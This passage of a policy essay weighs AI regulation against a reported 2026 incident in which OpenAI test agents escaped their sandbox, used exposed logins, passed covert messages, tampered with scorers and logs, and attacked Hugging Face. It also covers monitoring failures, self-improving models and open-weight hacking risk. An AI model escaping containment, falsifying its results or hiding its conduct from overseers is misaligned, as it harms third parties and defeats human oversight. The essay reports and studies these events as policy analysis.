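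No customer was using a product in any of these tests, but one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, was a commercial model, as was GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model can be part of an application when a customer uses it and count as technology when its developer tests it, so Ng's distinction can depend on who is running a model and why.

Meta also revealed a hacking incident that summer. DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, an essay by a former OpenAI safety worker who now runs a nonprofit, says that neither Anthropic nor Meta had noticed its own incidents until OpenAI's became public. Both companies have disclosed much less than OpenAI, and it is unclear whether Meta's case involved a product.

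In another incident at OpenAI, in September, an internal model that was not part of any product exploited a mistake in the company's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. Lorica reports that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

A legislature could stretch the word "application" to cover a hacking test, much as it could for engineers who use a model to write software. But the trouble at OpenAI began earlier, on May 13, when an agent in a training run used somebody's exposed login to look on Hugging Face for a file it needed. If training also counts as an application, Ng's distinction between applications and models disappears.

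### The case for blaming the test environment

*'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports an interview in which LeCun blames the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs in it. Support from several security experts, most of whom have no stake in his dispute with Anthropic, strengthens his explanation.

Some experts think the agents did what OpenAI asked. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in an interview the day after OpenAI's disclosure, "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, blamed a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had given the models the access to carry out. She thinks the word "rogue" confuses people about this, according to Common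 Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. In these accounts, the agents had no aim of their own and pursued a high score only because OpenAI had set them to get one.

Others think OpenAI built the sandbox badly. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes researcher Martin Boone as saying an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, another security specialist, called the breach a huge failure of control. OpenAI's environment was connected to a server that fetched software for the agents, and the agents got out through that server.

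People could also have stopped the tests. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct 64 days of missed chances:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing was shut down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
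| July 5 | An alert led staff to find that agents had taken over an internal server | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | Confirmed its models' role on July 20 and shut the research models down on July 23 |
| July 29 | One copy was still running | Completed the shutdown |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also told a House committee that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

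Bessent accused the companies of seeking an exemption from liability. That was a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI, however, had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Bessent's principle goes well beyond Ng's. Taken literally, it would make developers pay for harm that customers do with their models, which Ng has opposed since 2023.

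### How well the reply fits the evidence

The agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to complete the exercises, but not in the way it had asked. OpenAI had told them to use a particular flaw and had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

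Ng told the Senate that the chance of a leading AI system going rogue and choosing a goal that involved wiping out humanity was under 1 in 1,000. The incident weakens two of his reasons. One was that advanced systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but the agents at OpenAI seem to have known roughly where the limits were and gone past them anyway. The other was that other AI systems would raise the alarm. According to DT Next, none of the 1,200 agents reported the attack to OpenAI, though some refused to take part and called it unethical. An attack on one company to pass a test is very far from human extinction, so the incident is only weak evidence about Ng's estimate itself.

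The criticism of the sandbox is mostly right, but Anthropic's tests suggest that what happens after a leak depends partly on the model. Models in those tests had open internet access 141,006 times and broke into real companies in three cases, or about one in 47,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's agents had many impossible exercises, which gave them more reason to look outside the sandbox. Still, thezvi has a point that a well-trained model should have stopped and alerted Anthropic once it had reason to think a target was real, and a more secure sandbox wouldn't fix a model that doesn't do this.

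Human oversight would probably have prevented the attack, since stopping the tests after any of the first three warnings would have been enough. The overseers would have had to act on alerts, because they couldn't have read everything. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes 583 hours, or about 15 people working full days for the five days of the exchange, and the agents' transcripts were far longer. OpenAI's monitors found something in June, but staff let the test continue. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that companies also need to decide what they must do when a monitor finds something.

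OpenAI also concludes in its report that its product guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the prototype was more dangerous in the laboratory than GPT-5.6 Sol was in customers' hands, because OpenAI put stronger safeguards on the product than on the test. Ng's approach assumes that risk rises when a model reaches users, but it can fall when the model is a hacking agent that was tested with its safeguards off.

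### Whether existing law is enough

None of this shows that a new law is necessary, because breaking into computers and carelessly causing harm both have legal consequences already.

The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times said the agents' conduct might be a string of white-collar felonies if a human had done it. But software can't be a defendant, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff wanted to break into Hugging Face. Carrying on after several alerts looks careless, but the Act requires intent. Victims can also sue under the Act for some losses, but it expressly excludes claims over negligently designed software.

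Ordinary negligence law is a better fit, because it requires showing only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The evidence against OpenAI looks strong. Besides the alerts, two employees had written to executives months earlier that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus expects high punitive damages if anyone sues, and compares the case to that of the Ford Pinto, which Ford sold despite warnings about its fuel tank.

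OpenAI could answer that nobody foresaw an attack on an outside company. Jingxuan He, who helped build ExploitGym, said that models had cheated on it before but had always stayed inside the sandbox (Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). But agents at OpenAI had already used strangers' Hugging Face logins in May, which weakens that defense.

Hugging Face might still recover very little. In many states, negligence law doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach and replacing passwords, unless someone is hurt or property is damaged. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. Some victims also won't want to sue a company they work with. After the disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

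A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI told it four days later that agents from OpenAI's own tests were responsible. Had OpenAI not traced the attack, Hugging Face might never have found out. Anthropic and Meta initially missed their own incidents, so their victims could hardly have relied on the companies to tell them. A duty to monitor tests and report serious incidents would make existing law easier to enforce.

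Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic about existing law. They regard the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which companies can be held accountable like any other business, and warn that talk of rogue agents helps OpenAI present it as unforeseeable. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Public agencies don't need a victim willing to sue, and they can demand documents that METR never saw. If one of them wins a penalty or a binding change in OpenAI's practices, that will be good evidence that punishing such failures doesn't require a frontier AI bill.

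Punishing OpenAI afterwards would be acceptable in a case like this one, where a solvent company did damage that another company could repair. The former OpenAI worker asks in DT Next whether the agents would have taken down a hospital's computers if that had served their goal. Nobody knows, but if they had, damages would have come too late for some patients.

### What the reply concedes

If LeCun is right that bad sandboxes caused the incidents, the remedy is a better sandbox, which only the developer can build, before there is a product. His explanation is a good argument against the idea that the agents rebelled, but it gives little support for leaving development unregulated, because it places the fault in development. His remark in Seoul that AI is safer than building jets also assumed proper safety standards, which in this case would have to apply to testing.

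Someone who accepts the explanation can still oppose new rules, because blaming OpenAI means only that it should have taken more care, which negligence law already requires. Ng's advice to hold the humans behind an AI system responsible is consistent with this. But neither he nor LeCun can easily argue that the law should not apply to a model until somebody sells it, because negligence law already applies before a sale.

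Lawmakers could add advance duties without giving up much of Ng's view. A factory that makes electric motors has to follow fire codes and workplace safety rules, even though the law leaves most decisions about the motors to the company. Similarly, lawmakers could require a developer that tests hacking agents to keep them off the live internet, store logs where the agents can't change them, and give someone on duty the authority and instructions to stop a test. These rules would govern the company's laboratory work and leave it free to release whatever it likes.

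The burden would probably be modest for the largest developers, since OpenAI has already adopted similar measures. According to Lorica, it now cuts off live internet access during training, uses several layers of isolation and uses its strongest models to attack its own defenses. These measures might be expensive for a small company, but a rule could apply only to those who test highly capable agents with their safeguards off. Even SB 1047 would have required relatively little here, because its heavier duties exempted evaluation. The main requirements for these tests would have been the safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down.

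Containment rules would not be enough if the models themselves are part of the problem. The September incident happened after OpenAI had spent weeks improving its security. Developers may also have to show how a model behaves when it finds a gap in its containment, for example by planting a harmless one and checking whether the model uses or reports it. Requiring such a test of the model would go further than a factory's fire code does.

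### Models that build their successors

Testing ends after days or weeks, but a developer can keep using a model in its own research indefinitely. The essay in DT Next objects in particular to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. The worry is that this could create serious risk even if the company never releases the models.

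The July incident shows on a small scale how this might happen. Some of the prototype's training took place in the weeks when agents could use the first message board. OpenAI then closed the board and cleaned the server, but within days agents running the prototype had found another way to pass messages. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* explains that training had reinforced the behavior, so the agents continued it after the board was closed.

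A developer might use an unreleased model to write part of its successor's training data and grade the successor's answers. The model could pass on a habit of falsifying results without anyone intending it, and could make the successor look safer than it is. Agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with the scorer and with their own logs, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A developer that relied on similar agents to check a new model might get false results.

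Faster development would make this worse. If each new generation has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that the developer's tests miss, a company that builds one generation a year has a 5 percent chance of such a flaw that year. A company that builds six has a 26 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^6), and less time to look for it. A law that applied only once the company sold a product might not apply until the sixth generation, if it applied at all.

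These are still mostly predictions. There is no well-documented case of a model corrupting its successor, and a flawed model that stays in a sealed laboratory can't directly hurt anyone outside. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, would presumably expect the process to stall. But the sandboxes of 2026 were not sealed. A model that helps with research is also harder to isolate than a model taking a test, because it needs access to the company's code and computers.

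This concern is hard to write into a law. Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. Engineers regularly do both, often in the same piece of work. He asks whether an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results would count as the second kind. A law that includes such agents would cover a great deal of routine research, but one that excludes them may miss most of what worries people.

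Lawmakers could regulate what a model has permission to do instead of defining self-improvement. A rule might apply to any frontier model that can change training code, training data or safety tests without a person's approval. Auditors could check these permissions in a company's records much more easily than they could judge whether research counts as self-improvement. The weak point is the approval. An engineer who has to approve 500 changes a day would need more than eight hours to spend one minute on each, and the approvals will soon provide very little oversight.

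Lorica finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, though he asks who would set the criteria. Amodei's proposed waiting period is based partly on the same idea. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to make developers offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in research. Public use may never reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

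## Whether control of uses works after model weights are public

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. If it had already published the prototype's weights, other people could have kept running copies. Ng's approach depends on controlling what people do with a model. Once the weights are public, the company that knows the model best can no longer help control how people use it.

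### What a developer can no longer do

Suppose a criminal asks a model on a developer's servers to help break into hospital networks. The model may refuse, because the developer trained it to. If the criminal rewords the request and the model complies, a separate program that filters requests and answers may block the reply. If the filter misses it, monitoring software may flag the account for asking about hospital networks all week. The developer can then suspend the account, alert the police and fix the weakness for all users at once. If the model proves too dangerous to offer, the developer can withdraw it.

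| Control | While the developer hosts the model | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stop many dangerous requests | Come with the weights, but not securely |
| Filters | Check requests and answers | Work only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring | Can connect requests made over weeks | Ends for the developer |
| Suspension | Cuts off a user who attempts misuse | Ends |
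| Corrections | Reach all users at once | Reach only people who choose the new version |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model away from everyone | Stops only new official downloads |

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* said that a developer permanently loses control of a model once its weights are public, because people can copy the weights and run them on private systems.

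Losing safeguards matters less if they were weak to begin with. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Some closed models did badly too, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Another group found hundreds of general jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still fix their models.

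Some control can pass to the companies that rent out computers. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of four data center chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model, and that company can watch for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. However, a well-funded gang can buy its own machines, and the need for expensive hardware may not last long. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

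### How far open models are behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Even the newer figure may understate the lag. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests of general ability, the average gap was 8 points. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

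AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models at hacking, though probably the best open model when it came out.

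Later tests suggest that the lag in hacking is toward the longer end of AISI's range. In October, Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 exercises involving flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of them and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

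A lag of four to seven months gives defenders some warning. The first closed models able to take over The Last Ones appeared in April 2026, so that lag would put the first comparable open model between August and November. Kimi K3 completed a takeover slightly earlier, in July, but not reliably. It succeeded in one of ten attempts and on average reached only step 17 of 32, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the harder Zero Energy network, came out in September. With the same lag, an open model that can do this might arrive between January and April 2027.

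The difference between four months and seven matters. Suppose an organization has 1,000 known flaws in its systems and each month repairs half of those that remain. It would have about 62 left after four months and about 8 after seven.

These estimates count from the day a closed model is released. If its developer first spends two months testing it and tells software makers what it can do, a four-month lag gives them six months to prepare. Software makers can use that time only if somebody tests the model and passes on the results, so even people who expect every capability to become public eventually have a reason to support upstream duties.

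### What open models add to existing risks

Publishing a model does harm only if it helps people do something they couldn't easily do already. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added danger "marginal risk" and defines it relative to everything else an attacker could use, including search engines and closed models.

Their framework has six steps. The list applies them to criminals who attack organizations that haven't installed a security fix.

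1. Identify the threat. A criminal group studies a published fix, works out which flaw it repairs, and breaks into organizations that still have the flaw.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. It is already large, because most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't repaired, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).
3. List the existing defenses. They include automatic updates, intrusion detection, backups and criminal law.
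4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. Firefox's developers can deliver updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment has fewer options.
6. State what is uncertain. Epoch's test was research and not a crime, and some criminals could have got similar help from a closed model by getting past its safeguards.

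In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not shown how much open models added to the risk. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They were more worried about sexual deepfakes, where open models had already made the harm worse.

Their conclusion about hacking no longer holds in 2026. Besides Epoch's result, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. That doesn't prove the hackers would have failed without the model, but this kind of evidence was missing in 2024. The question is still open in biology, because the trial by Hong and colleagues used only models from mid-2025.

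The framework is still useful, but a regulator who compares each new open model only with the previous one may approve them all while the total risk grows. If every release made an attack 20 percent cheaper than the one before, no single release would look very dangerous, but after ten releases the attack would cost about 11 percent of the original price (0.8^10). A regulator can avoid this by comparing new models with the tools available on a fixed date, but would then sometimes restrict a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

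### Controls that still work after release

A person who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence would normally order pieces of DNA from a company. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. This is an example of what Ng meant by choking off the path to a bioweapon.

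Screening of synthetic DNA orders has gaps, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After the software's makers updated it, it caught nearly all of those most likely to work. Screening companies can improve their defenses after a new model appears, which is an advantage over safeguards inside weights that the developer can't recall. But screening doesn't stop someone who obtains a dangerous organism in another way.

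Software repair is the best test of Ng's claim that finding flaws favors defenders. He told the Senate that some of the most secure software is open source because anyone can inspect it and people fix its flaws quickly. This reasoning is sound when the software's maker finds a flaw first, because one fix can protect every user. Some events in 2026 support him. Z.ai warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

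But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. In a similar test on Windows, the slowest of its eight successful attacks took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios. Organizations need longer because they have to check that an update won't crash their systems, and many updates require downtime. An organization that takes 14 days to install a fix would be vulnerable for all but about the first six hours.

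Epoch's Firefox result is even less favorable to Ng, who credits openness with making software secure, because GLM-5.3 is an open model and Firefox is open source. Firefox's developers had published the fixes before delivering them to users, which gave attackers a head start.

Ng's claim therefore seems to hold for companies that find flaws early and update their users automatically, but not for organizations that are slow to install fixes. He made an exception for cases where attackers have far better tools, which may be the usual situation for a small hospital. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes a similar point in The Next Web, writing that ransomware gangs change tactics within a week but hospitals can't. Lawmakers could require software makers to deliver a fix on the day they publish it, and pay for updates at hospitals.

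Criminal law also still applies after release. It can deter someone who lives within reach of the police and has something to lose, such as a student who makes sexual images of a classmate. It works less well against the attackers CrowdStrike described, since investigators may have to identify people in one country for crimes in a dozen others. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no record with the developer, so the police lose evidence that the developer of a hosted model could have provided.

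### What developers can do before release

Testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one because the developer can't control an open model afterward. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Security partners vetted by Z.ai tested the model during the delay. DeepLearning.AI concluded in its article that the episode lent both sides credibility. That seems right, since Z.ai considered the release dangerous enough to prepare for but still released the weights.

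DeepSeek went further on paper. In December 2026 it published a policy with three risk levels for models whose weights it might release:

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek would do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Publish the weights after routine tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the best models overall | Analyze whether it crosses defined danger limits before deciding |
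| L3 | At least equal to the best models overall | Keep the weights private unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin |

The risk areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek would test every such model without the protections of its online service, which is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. The document disappeared from the company's website within a day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on saved copies. A policy that a company can remove overnight binds it less than a law would, and DeepSeek would also have judged its own tests. Level L1 compares models only with their predecessors, which is a weakness because each release raises the baseline for the next.

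Testing can only reveal a danger, but developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and removed texts related to biological threats from some of the training data. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation for training. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as unfiltered ones, and they resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after training.

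This is the most encouraging result for people who want both open weights and safety, because filtering removes dangerous knowledge instead of relying on the model to withhold it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. GLM-5.3 is also about 46 times as large as the models in the study, and a larger model might work out more of the missing information.

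The method is probably harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can repair software has learned most of what it needs to attack it. Chinese developers have tried to separate the two skills. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. There seems to be no public evidence yet of how much ability these models lost, or how easily someone could restore it.

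The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have done poorly in hacking exercises because its training data included few answers about advanced attacks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic's filters block requests for such attacks. If both the accusation and the explanation are correct, safeguards on a closed American model made an open Chinese one less dangerous. Nobody has proved either, however, and the exercises may have been harder than the tests on which Kimi K3 did well.

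Developers must protect weights they don't intend to publish, because theft has much the same result as release. At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes about 43 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to one hundredth of that speed would lengthen the copy to about three days and give staff a much better chance of noticing. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, although he gives no proof. He thinks Congress could require companies to solve the problem before they train more powerful models.

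### Developers in other countries

A duty on American developers doesn't bind Chinese companies, which lead in open-weight models and publish their weights worldwide. This is a serious objection to upstream rules. If the United States had prohibited American companies from publishing models as capable as GLM-5.3, American criminals could still have downloaded GLM-5.3. The public would have gained little, and American start-ups would have had fewer domestic models to build on.

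The European Union can fine a foreign developer that does business there, but it can't delete copies of the public weights, and a developer without European revenue has little to fear from a fine.

The objection is much weaker for models that are ahead of every open model. Most of these are closed American models, and duties to test them, guard their weights and warn software makers don't depend on what Chinese companies do. If an American company published a model seven months ahead of the best Chinese open model, defenders would also lose those seven months to prepare. The objection therefore supports letting American companies publish models that add little to what foreign companies have already released, but it doesn't support exempting the most capable models from duties.

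China may also restrict its own companies. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or prohibit, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might restrict the foreign use of "world-leading" models. Alibaba then announced its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. It is unclear how officials would apply the draft to weights that anyone can download.

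Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not decided how to balance openness and control. In a conference speech in July, President Xi Jinping had said that countries should encourage open source and had also asked them to keep AI secure and controllable. People who cite only the first remark as evidence that China will publish everything leave out his call for security and control.

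Some Americans would answer that their country shouldn't accept any rule that slows it down while China is catching up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Chinese models have stayed months behind in repeated tests, yet people still describe China as about to overtake the United States. She is writing about proposals to slow AI development, but her question also applies to duties on developers. If no lead is ever large enough, the argument rules out every law on model developers, however small its burden.

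### The case for open weights

Advocates of open weights argue that openness has benefits, as well as that restrictions won't work. According to Kitson, LeCun considers it a fundamental flaw that the leading American models are closed. He saw what outside developers built with Meta's Llama models after their release. He also backs Project Tapestry, an open-source effort to combine the views of AI assistants from different cultures, and compares this variety to having many newspapers. The comparison is a good argument against relying on two or three companies for information, but it doesn't show that every model must be open, since a country could have several competing assistants with private weights.

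In 2026, Ng was concerned about who decides what people may do with a model. During the export restrictions that June, even American customers lost access to Anthropic's most advanced models, while software built on downloaded weights would have kept working. This is strong evidence for Ng's argument about access, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

Jensen Huang argued to House committees on December 1, 2026, that the freedom to build with AI should be "not limited to a handful of companies" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*). He also told them that researchers can use open models to evaluate AI systems and their safety, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires the weights. A developer could give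 selected researchers access under contract, but then it would choose who examines its model.

Models with public weights do compete with closed models on price. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, running a simulated attack with 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable in these tests, but it would be good enough for many ordinary tasks at about one seventieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.5. Cheap models save money for criminals as well as start-ups, apart from any costs that regulation adds.

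Huang has an interest in the outcome because open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains. Nvidia also owns Hugging Face, which distributes many of the models. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25 signatories when Huang publicized the open letter on open weights in July. OpenAI and Google later signed. Amodei objected to parts of the letter because he thinks a sufficiently capable open model could help people turn public information into a biological weapon. Each man could be sincere even though he would benefit if his view were right.

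They are also closer than they appear in the letter. Huang opposes "premature restrictions", but he told Congress that AI policy involves "real risks and difficult tradeoffs" (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He also asked for rigorous evaluation and suitable safeguards for both open and closed models. He doesn't seem to have said whether the law should require them, or what should happen if an open model fails the evaluation.

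Delaying publication of the weights could be enough in some cases. If a developer waited several months before publishing a model with unusual hacking ability, software makers could use the time to repair flaws, and most of the benefits that LeCun, Ng and Huang describe would remain. Delay helps much less where defenders have no equivalent of a software patch, as with some biological weapons. A developer may then have to choose between publishing a model trained without the dangerous material and keeping the weights private.
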